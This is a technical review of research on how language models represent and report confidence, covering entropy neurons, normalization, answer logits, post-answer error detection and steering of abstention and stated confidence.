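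"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the normalization divisor fixed did not significantly change the effect of the random neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect of the entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction. In LLaMA2 7B, holding the activations of entropy neurons fixed changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the top-ranked token. The paper also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma models.

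One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small appears to hedge the model's predictions. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The logits in the table show why this can help. Halving them raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the top token is correct, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third token is correct.

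The team also studied this neuron by giving the model 100 tokens of text followed by an exact repeat. Predictions became much more confident during the repeat, when the model could copy the earlier text. Limiting the neuron to its average activation from the first 100 tokens reduced the entropy during the repeat by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

Part of the neuron's input came from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Disabling one induction head significantly lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling two more as well brought it close to its level on the first 100 tokens.

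These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations behind gain variability in V1, because they show that the network uses the signal. But they also show that high activation doesn't always mean an uncertain prediction, since the neuron became more active on repeated text, where the model was most confident.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a signal in Gemma 2 2B that follows uncertainty more closely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many separate features. A pair of features in the directions that the output matrix shrinks almost to zero correlated strongly with the entropy of the output. Removing the information in these features lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers held RMSNorm's divisor fixed. Other features in the same directions had almost no effect on entropy,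 so these directions have other uses too.

Under the normalization view, changing an uncertainty signal should alter how widely a model's answers spread but not which answer it prefers. Entropy neurons largely fit that prediction. The signal should also appear where the model first represents the matter in question, but these neurons are in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues looked only in that layer because it feeds directly into the final normalization. Earlier layers could therefore contain similar signals.

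### Falling back on common words

Stolfo and colleagues also found a way of regulating confidence that doesn't depend on normalization. When a language model is very uncertain about the next token, it can reasonably fall back on predicting each token according to its overall frequency. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, outputs with higher entropy were closer to these frequencies.

The team found "token frequency neurons," which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test while preventing the logits from moving in the direction of token frequency. For the five neurons they selected, the loss changed substantially less under this restriction.

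One token frequency neuron made the output less confident and closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The model apparently already predicted common tokens too often. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron affects some tokens differently from others, so it can change which one ranks first. Its effect resembles an observer relying more on prior expectations when a pattern is faint, rather than a change in gain.

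### Removing normalization

Baroni and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 needs normalization by removing it. They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each change so it could adapt. All four sizes of GPT-2 still predicted text almost as well as before.

Entropy neurons stopped working when normalization was removed, as the proposed mechanism implies. Fixing any of the three strongest at its average activation increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization.

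The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of entropy neurons explains only part of this, because the change was so large. The attention and feed-forward layers also had to process inputs whose size varied more. Normalization thus helps calibrate GPT-2's predictions, but the model can predict likely next tokens without it.

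### Copying and post-training

The work on repeated text suggested that entropy neurons restrain copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that contradicted what a model had learnt. One prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, then began the same sentence again for the model to finish. Phi-1.5 normally answered "English", but answered "Japanese" after the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average activation.

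Such changes were uncommon. Among Phi-1.5's answers that had matched neither the prompt nor its own knowledge, fixing the entropy neurons switched 2.5% to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among answers that had come from its own knowledge, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. For Phi-1.5, GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, fixing the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than fixing about 99 of 100 random sets did. In Mistral and Pythia, the effect was less distinct from that of random sets.

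These results suggest that entropy neurons do more than scale all the logits together. The models always gave the top-ranked token, so shrinking every logit by the same factor could not have changed any answer. The neurons must also affect particular tokens directly. This effect may be small, but it is enough to change the answer when the top tokens have similar logits. Entropy neurons also differ between models. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that met the other criteria did not have the long output vectors that first drew attention to entropy neurons in GPT-2.

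Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, often makes models overconfident. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for an explanation in the entropy neurons of Llama and Mistral models. They took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and picked the ten of these with the most uniform effect on the logits. Many of the same neurons met these criteria before and after post-training, and their measurements hardly changed.

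Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. Their evidence rules out a major change in the neurons' output weights, but it is less informative about how active the neurons are. Post-training could change earlier layers so that the same neurons respond more or less strongly, and comparing output weights would not reveal this. Measuring activations on the same text before and after post-training would be a better test.

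### Counting evidence in small transformers

Work on much smaller networks has found another use for the final normalization. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports on 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, trained on sequences of artificial symbols. Each group of three symbols represented a cause and its two effects, in random order. Each effect matched the cause 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the set of symbols. When the cause came last, the model had to predict it from the effects.

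Suppose each effect matches the cause 80% of the time. The probability of the matching cause should be 80% after one effect and 94% after two that agree. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour, the second effect doubles the evidence from 1.39 to 2.77. If the two effects disagree, they cancel and the probability should be 50%.

The attention layer couldn't do this addition because it roughly averaged the vectors for the two symbols. The average of two agreeing pieces of evidence is no larger than the stronger one, so the part of the residual stream that represented the cause encoded which way the evidence pointed but not how much there was.

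The final LayerNorm supplied most of the missing strength. Each symbol's vector also had a part that indicated which of the three variables the symbol stood for, and these parts partly cancelled when the model averaged two symbols. This made the vector shorter, so LayerNorm divided by a smaller number and amplified the evidence about the cause. Suppose the evidence has size 1 and the other part has size 3. The total length is √10, or 3.16, and normalizing to length 1 leaves 0.32 for the evidence. If averaging halves the other part to 1.5, the length falls to 1.80 and the evidence rises to 0.55, which is 1.75 times as much.

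Mohammadpour and Franke call this accumulation gain, and two tests support it. In each model, they left one set of symbols out of part of the training, so the model never learnt to predict that set's cause from both effects together. When it had to make that prediction, the vector shrank only 67% as much as it did for the other sets, and the log-odds fell short of double. They also added evidence directly to the residual stream. The same addition moved the prediction further after two effects than after one, by about the ratio expected from the change in the divisor.

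This is closer to the cortical idea than entropy neurons are, because one signal carries the direction of the evidence and the normalizer adjusts for its amount. But the divisor shrinks as evidence and certainty increase, which is again the reverse of Hénaff and colleagues' model. The amplification also depends on how these tiny networks averaged their inputs, and Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results don't transfer directly to large models.

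### Differences that limit the comparison

A transformer has no counterpart to gain variability, because it uses the same divisors each time it processes the same text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the residual-stream vectors at any layer fully determine the probabilities for the next token. Measuring gain across different wordings would not provide a counterpart, because the changes in wording would themselves cause variation.

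The purpose of normalization is different too. Ba and colleagues wanted to keep activations stable during training, not to represent uncertainty, so the resemblance between the equations is not evidence of a shared function. A trained network can still use normalization for something else, as entropy neurons do, but researchers have to find a signal there and test what it does.

The most important difference from cortex for self-knowledge is that entropy neurons regulate uncertainty over the next token. That uncertainty can be high when a model could word the same correct answer in several ways, and low when it is about to give a wrong answer.

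Du and colleagues' results suggest that information about truth can be available separately. They found a direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B that distinguished true statements from false ones with 77–97% accuracy on six sets of simple statements. Adding this direction to the hidden states or subtracting it could reverse whether the model judged a statement true or false. The direction was similar before and after post-training. However, the researchers supplied the statements, so the result does not show that the model checks its own answers.

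Entropy neurons might still affect confidence in single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Suppose that on two questions the chosen letter leads its only rival by 2 logits, giving 88% confidence in both answers. If entropy neurons halve the lead on the second question, confidence in that answer falls to 73%. This would improve discrimination if the model tends to be wrong when these neurons are more active. An experimenter could test this by fixing the neurons at their average activation and recalculating the AUROC on only the questions where the model's answer stays the same.

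## Whether a model's confidence is the strength of its answer or a separate evaluation

Under the evidence-readout account, if a model's chosen answer leads its only rival by 2 logits, that lead is the model's confidence. Under the second-order account, a further signal forms after the model has answered. In 2026, Dharshan Kumaran and others at Google DeepMind tested both accounts in a series of studies that used methods adapted from neuroscience.

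### Testing answer logits with pictures

Kumaran and colleagues showed models simple pictures and asked questions with two possible answers, such as which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. They recorded the logit difference between the two answers and looked for four patterns that the readout account predicts:

1. The model chooses an answer more often when the picture favours it more strongly.
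2. The logit difference rises steadily with the evidence for that answer.
3. Among pictures with equally strong evidence, the model is right more often when the logit difference is larger in either direction.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones, which is the folded X.

To test the last two patterns, the team needed internal evidence that varied while stimulus strength stayed the same. Neural noise provides this variation in animals. The models have no such noise, so the team made many versions of each picture that differed only in irrelevant details. In the contrast task, they gave every patch new random noise and kept the contrasts fixed. In a size task, they shifted two circles by up to 6 pixels before asking which was larger. In a shape task, they varied the position and size of a figure before asking whether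 it was more angular or more round. This method also guards against crediting a model with confidence when it has only recognized which questions are hard.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, showed all four patterns on all three tasks. In the contrast task, the size of the logit difference separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.907. Evidence strength alone gave 0.864, and the two combined gave 0.926.

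Results were similar for two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B, except that when Gemma 3 answered wrongly about contrast, its logit difference stayed flat instead of falling. The team left out Gemma 4's size task because the model scored only 51%. They also tested a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3, on contrast and found the folded X again. A reasoning model's logits become extreme once it has written its conclusion, so the team cut off the reasoning at 90% of its length and read the logits at that point.

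A constant bias could produce some of these patterns without any variation in the evidence. Suppose a model's logit difference between "below" and "above" is ten times the difference in size between the circles, minus 1 because the model leans towards "above":

| Larger circle | Difference in size | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 0.05 | −0.5 | "Above" (wrong) |
| Below | 0.08 | −0.2 | "Above" (wrong) |
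| Above | 0.05 | −1.5 | "Above" (right) |
| Above | 0.08 | −1.8 | "Above" (right) |

As the evidence gets stronger, the logit difference grows for right answers and shrinks for wrong ones, a pattern called the folded X. At each strength of evidence, the difference is larger for right answers. Qwen was biased against answering "below". The fitted curve for its choices implies that it would give that answer only about 12.5% of the time for circles of equal size. The shape task is more convincing because the team placed the boundary between angular and round where each model switched its own answer, and the folded X still appeared. For Gemma 3's size task, the team also repeated the equal-evidence analysis around the model's own boundary, and the result held.

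### Memory, complex scenes and the limits of the test

The team next asked the models which of two large cities had more people, for 50,000 pairs of cities. Qwen was right on 61.8%. The folded X appeared again in both Qwen and Gemma 3 12B. Among pairs with similar population ratios, answers with larger logit differences were right more often. But Qwen's AUROC was only 0.59. The comparison is also less well controlled than the one with pictures, because two pairs of cities with the same population ratio are still different questions. One pair may be two famous capitals and the other two places the model has hardly read about. The logit difference could therefore partly reflect how familiar the cities are.

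The folded X disappeared in more complex scenes. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 were given computer-generated images of coloured objects, blurred to different degrees, and answered whether two groups contained the same number of objects or whether an object of a certain kind was present. The logit difference still helped predict whether an answer was right, and including it as a predictor alongside blur level raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. For wrong answers, however, the size of the logit difference stayed roughly flat as the images got sharper, and in Qwen's counting task it rose.

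Kumaran and colleagues argue that this does not refute the readout account. Raising the contrast of one patch favours one answer, whereas blur removes information without favouring either, and nobody knows how it changes the model's internal evidence. For example, blur might make two objects look like one, giving the model strong evidence for a wrong count. The theory predicts the folded X only when the experimenter knows how the stimulus affects the evidence. This defence is fair, but it leaves the theory with no firm prediction for most questions people ask language models, because the strength of the evidence can rarely be measured.

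Even the simple tasks cannot show whether the logits represent true probability or raw evidence, because the team did not vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. Suppose the model is 88% accurate on clear pictures when the logit difference is 2. If it is also 88% accurate on grainy pictures at that difference, the logits already reflect the lower reliability of the evidence, as a true probability would. If its accuracy on grainy pictures falls to 75%, the logits are closer to raw evidence.

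The team also tested whether Qwen could act on this signal. After each answer about contrast, they showed Qwen the picture and its answer again and asked it whether to give the answer to the user or abstain. They told it to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct.

| | Share of trials | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| Answers given | 12.3% | 99.95% |
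| Answers withheld | 87.7% | 91.2% |

Qwen was good at choosing which answers to give. The logit difference predicted when Qwen would abstain better than the strength of the evidence did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796). A rule that withheld the answers with the smallest logit differences agreed with Qwen's decisions on 91.6% of trials. If both withheld answers at Qwen's rate, they would agree on 78% of trials by chance.

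But Qwen did not apply the 60% threshold. It withheld about ten right answers for every wrong one, so most of the withheld answers must have had a better than 60% chance of being right. The team chose this threshold because Qwen almost always abstained under stricter prompts and almost always answered under more permissive ones. The experiment shows good discrimination, but it gives no reason to think that Qwen compared a calibrated probability with 60%.

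### A signal just after the answer

The experiments with pictures support the claim that answer logits work as confidence on simple choices, but they do not test the stronger claim that nothing else in the model adds information. Testing that requires looking at what happens after the model answers.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how a model arrives at its stated confidence. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions. In a new prompt, it was then given each question with its own answer and rated the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

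The model might work out a rating only when it is about to write one, or it might already have evaluated the answer by then. To find out, the team studied the line break immediately after the answer. The request for a rating came later in the prompt, and a token cannot read later ones, so any evaluation at the line break must have formed without that request. The team compared this position with the next token and with the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. They intervened in five ways:

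- **Steering.** They took the average hidden state for 25 answers with the highest rating and subtracted the average for 25 with the lowest, using only correct answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token after the line break did nothing. This counts against the idea that confidence first forms at the final colon.
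- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which reduced ratings to the lowest level. Restoring the original state of the line break at one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The line break therefore carries enough information to restore part of the rating without help from the answer's own tokens.
- **Noising.** They replaced the state at the line break with an average over other trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the model normally uses some of the information there.
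- **Swapping.** They copied the state at the line break from one trial into another. A state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect. The question and answer stayed the same, so the state must carry information about confidence as well as about the content of a particular answer.
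- **Attention blocking.** They stopped the final colon from reading the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token did, so the colon does not evaluate the answer from scratch. Stopping the colon from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings when the prompt was short.

The blocking experiment leaves open another route for information about the answer, through the words of the instruction, which come between the answer and the final colon. With the longer prompt, which had over a hundred such tokens, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect. The team then blocked every later token's access to the last token of the answer, which changed half of the ratings. When only the line break had access, 20% changed. The line break can therefore pass on much of the information, but some of the evaluation may still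 happen while the model processes the instructions.

The team also tried steering, patching and noising at the token just before the answer, whose final state determines the logits for the answer's first token. None of these interventions affected the ratings, which is some of the best evidence against the view that confidence is purely a readout of the answer's strength.

Finally, they compared the ratings with six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the minimum. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. The state at the line break explained a further 38%. The ratings therefore contained much that the token probabilities lacked, but they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which had an AUROC of 0.75.

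### Detecting and correcting errors

A second evaluation would be more useful if it could find mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and told it to answer again. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling could not improve the second answers.

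Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its first answers were right, roughly 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Gemma could therefore identify some of its own preferred answers as probably mistaken, as the second-order account predicts.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a pure readout cannot indicate that the chosen answer is probably wrong, because the signal that selected an answer always favours it. That is true of a choice between two options, where the favourite has at least a 50% chance, but a trivia question has many possible answers. If a model gives its favourite a 30% probability and spreads the rest over dozens of alternatives, a readout would correctly indicate that the favourite is probably wrong.

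The relationship between Gemma's verdicts and its token probabilities is more informative. The team measured how well different kinds of information predicted whether Gemma would accept an answer:

| Information used | AUROC for Gemma's verdict |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.668 |
| Token probability and stated confidence | 0.832 |
| Token probability and whether the answer was right | 0.766 |
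| All three | 0.865 |

Knowing whether the answer was right improved the prediction of Gemma's verdict even when token probability was already known. The verdicts therefore contained information about correctness that this measure of token probability missed, as the second-order account predicts. But the measure was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which also depends on how many ways the same answer can be worded. Agreement in meaning between repeated answers would be a stronger first-order measure, and it might explain part of that extra information.

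Token probability was no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.48. Stated confidence reached 0.74. A probe on the line break after the answer reached 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of the model's outputs. This shows that the model's verdict on its answer has largely formed before it reads the request to check that answer. The probe was predicting the verdict, which was often wrong, so its score does not mean that the model can find 96% of its errors.

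Second answers raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which replacements would succeed. The probe did a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61 on 856 replacements. This suggests that the state after the answer contains a little information about whether the model can give a better one.

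The team also repeated the patching experiment. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated error detection, lowering d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. Removing the information at the line break alone left error detection intact because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. At some layers, disrupting both tokens impaired error detection more than disrupting the last token of the answer alone. The line break is therefore a convenient place to observe the evaluation, but the model can detect errors without the information there. The main findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

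### Whether confidence drives abstention

A signal can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested in four phases whether confidence plays a causal role, using factual questions with four options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, but could steer only Gemma because steering requires access to a model's hidden states.

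In the first phase, the models had to answer 1,000 questions. The team recorded the probability of each chosen option, after adjusting the temperature to improve calibration, and separately asked for stated confidence. The models could not yet abstain, so a decision to abstain could not influence these measurements.

In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how much relevant text the team could find on Wikipedia. The standardized effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any of the others. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was only recognizing types of question it tends to get wrong.

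The third phase was the steering experiment. The team found the direction in Gemma's hidden states that separated trials on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining from trials on which the preference was weak. They then pushed the hidden states one way or the other along this direction, at the token just before the answer:

| Steering | Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
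| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. The team used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several routes, to explain why steering worked. A shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect. A change in policy, meaning that Gemma became more or less willing to abstain at a given level of confidence, accounted for 26.2%.

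These results show that the direction affects abstention, but they are weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The team defined the direction by the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so it could represent a readiness to answer, whether or not the answer is right. The mediation analysis has a similar problem. At a temperature of zero, Gemma abstains whenever abstaining is more probable than every answer. For example, it abstains if abstaining has a probability of 40% and the best answer 35%, but it answers if steering changes these to 30% and 45%. The first route measures the change in the gap between these two probabilities, so it was almost bound to explain much of the effect.

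In the fourth phase, the team told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less when its confidence from the first phase was higher, and the two effects were about equally strong. It was much more cautious than instructed, however. The threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 98

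with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered until the threshold reached 80%, but it already abstained half the time at 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording. The team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold, so the result for Gemma depends on a favourable prompt.

Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the team accounted for token probability. The two measures correlated only loosely, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability did, so its influence on abstention does not imply that it improved the decisions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separates the two measures by steering abstention in Gemma 4 31B along a different direction for each. The direction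 for stated confidence comes from an earlier phase of the experiment, so it is less likely to simply represent the choice to abstain.

Steering at the token before the answer affected whether the model abstained, although it had no effect on stated confidence in the earlier study. These findings are compatible because the state at that token directly determines whether the model abstains when abstaining is an option, while a confidence rating comes after the answer and can use later processing. Abstention and stated confidence can also disagree. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it gave a number, but in 27% when it could abstain.

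### Objections and independent evidence

In the studies of ratings and error detection, the experimenters pasted an answer into a new prompt and the model judged it. The model had to process the answer again, much as it would process anyone else's text. Kumaran and colleagues reply that a transformer computes the same states for a piece of text whether it is writing or reading it. This is true if everything before the answer is also the same. But if the states are the same either way, the evaluation need not use any trace of how the model arrived at the answer.

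Kumaran and colleagues found support for this reading when they gave Gemma wrong answers that it had not written. Its d′ for telling right from wrong was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 when the supplied wrong answers were plausible, and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question. The same process can apparently judge any answer, and it does worst on the model's own errors, which are the wrong answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. This fits Fleming and Daw's comparison of confidence to a second observer who watches the same display. The result is evidence for a second evaluation, but not for special knowledge of how the model produced its first answer.

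The rating also depends on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options to a question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but depending on how confidence was measured, their total averaged between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answer, and between 198% and 315% when it appeared as the model's own. An evaluation based only on how well an answer fits the question would not depend on who appeared to have written it.

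Most of the mechanistic evidence comes from one group and a few open models. Besides Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the group studied stated confidence in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the line break worked in Magistral Small, but disrupting the line break did not affect its confidence ratings, perhaps because its written reasoning carried the same information.

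In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a direction for stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering along it moved Mistral's average confidence on mathematics questions from 23% to 99%. The models rated their chance of answering a question correctly without actually answering it. The result therefore independently supports the finding that researchers can steer stated confidence, but not the claim that an evaluation forms just after the answer.

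Miao and Ungar also found a direction that predicted how often a model answered each question correctly, and it was almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence. So an experimenter can make a model express more confidence by changing something that has little to do with its accuracy. The angle alone does not prove that the two signals are unrelated. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads one and a probe that reads the other will be at right angles but make the same predictions. Still, the finding shows why successful steering is not enough to establish what a direction represents.

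*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt by identifying a small set of components that raise a model's stated confidence. When the researchers substituted other answers, these components responded to whatever answer the model had apparently committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. These components are only part of what produces a rating, so the rating could still combine a real evaluation from elsewhere in the model with a general boost for any answer already given.

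Overall, the evidence favours two signals. On simple choices, answer logits behave much like a decision variable, and later processing adds a second signal that affects ratings, error detection and abstention. It is less certain how much this second signal helps predict correctness, because the experiments that found it either used open questions, where token probabilities are a crude measure of first-order confidence, or measured the model's own behaviour as the outcome. The picture tasks would allow a cleaner test of whether the model's state just after the answer helps predict which answers are right, among pictures with the same strength of evidence and the same logit difference.

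## What a model's stated confidence reports

A person who adds "90% sure" to an answer may be estimating the chance that it is right, or signalling that they are willing to stand by it. The two are usually correlated. The distinction matters for language models because their stated confidence often predicts mistakes less well than token probabilities do. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran, investigates which of the two a model's stated confidence follows.

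### Rating an answer and standing by it

The design comes from experiments in which rats sorted odours and then waited for water. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated its answer either in words on a ten-step scale or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. In the second phase, the model saw the question and its answer again and had to choose between giving the answer to a fictitious user and abstaining. A rat's waiting time is both its decision and the only measure of its confidence. The model's rating and decision are separate, so an experimenter can test whether the rating better predicts the decision or the answer's correctness.

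Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered up to 2,000 factual questions with four options and 500 harder science questions with ten, without reasoning first. The token probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80. The AUROCs were only 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence ratings in words and 0.50 to 0.68 for numerical ratings.

The same measure can show how well confidence separates the answers a model stands by from those it withholds. These are the AUROCs for the factual questions:

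| | Words: right or wrong | Words: commit or abstain | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

In every row, the rating in words is a better predictor of what the model will do than of whether it is right. Over both sets of questions, the median gap between the two was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.02 for token probability. However, token probability also shows a gap in Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, and it predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than the ratings in words did.

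The instructions in the second phase warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its factual answers instead of 72%, but the gap for stated confidence remained.

### Whether abstention only applies a cut-off

Ratings could predict abstention better than correctness even if they were purely estimates of truth. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 60% and gives the rest. Its ratings then predict abstention with an AUROC of 1, however badly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the first, a rating is a noisy estimate of truth, and the model abstains when that estimate falls below a cut-off. In the second, the rating also reflects a readiness to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

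To choose between them, the study used token probability as a stand-in for the evidence of truth. It fitted a straight line to predict each rating from token probability, then calculated the residual, which is the rating minus the prediction. If the line predicts 70% and the model wrote 80%, the residual is +10. Kumaran argues that under the first account the residual is only noise, so it should predict neither correctness nor abstention. For ratings in words, the residual predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When the study instead removed from token probability whatever the ratings could account for, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

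This rules out noise that enters only when the model writes its rating, but not noise that the rating and the decision share. Suppose the evidence gives every answer a 70% chance of being correct, and a hunch unrelated to the truth adds or subtracts 15 points. The model rates some answers 85% and stands by them, and rates others 55% and withholds them. Subtracting the 70% from each rating leaves +15 or −15, which perfectly predicts the model's decision but doesn't predict whether the answer is correct. A genuine but error-prone estimate of truth would therefore leave the same residual as a separate readiness to commit.

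The study also gives weight to cases where the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that answers with lower leftover confidence were right more often. Subtraction alone can produce this reversal when ratings bunch at the top of the scale. On the science questions, Gemma 4 rated almost 99% of its answers 100. Subtracting token probability from a nearly constant rating largely reverses token probability's ranking of the answers. The residual's AUROC was 0.22 for correctness and 0.18 for abstention, close to 1 minus token probability's 0.80 and 0.82. Kumaran treats that case as degenerate, but milder bunching could have a weaker effect of the same kind.

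Evidence from inside the models shows that ratings and decisions have a common source. A probe on Gemma 4's hidden state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. The text had not yet mentioned abstaining. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. The part of the stated-confidence direction that steered Gemma 4's abstentions was orthogonal to the direction for token probability. Either a readiness to commit to an answer or a poor estimate of its correctness, used for both the rating and the decision, would explain all these results.

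Four models that reason before answering, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think, showed the gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. But in these models, stated confidence was not clearly worse than token probability at predicting correctness. It did better in four of the seven comparisons that were possible, probably because reasoning pushes token probabilities to extremes.

### Information that does not reach the rating

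Some confidence ratings barely vary, so they can carry little information. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer and 0.84 for the best probe of its hidden states.

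*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a similar failure with pictures. Qwen2-VL-2B had to identify the food in about 100 photographs, each degraded in 18 ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout. When coarse resampling reduced accuracy to 92%, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and token probability had one of 0.95, though these figures depend on only eight mistakes. In very dark photographs, accuracy fell to 22% while stated confidence was still 87%. Token probability's AUROC was only 0.62 there, so the internal signal can also fail when a user most needs it.

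Miao and Ungar call the problem a failure of readout. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the accuracy direction, which was almost at right angles to the one for stated confidence, explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model answered each question correctly. To correct the ratings, they used their probe for the accuracy direction to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then steered the hidden states by the amount that usually produced a matching rating.

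| Expected calibration error on mathematics questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

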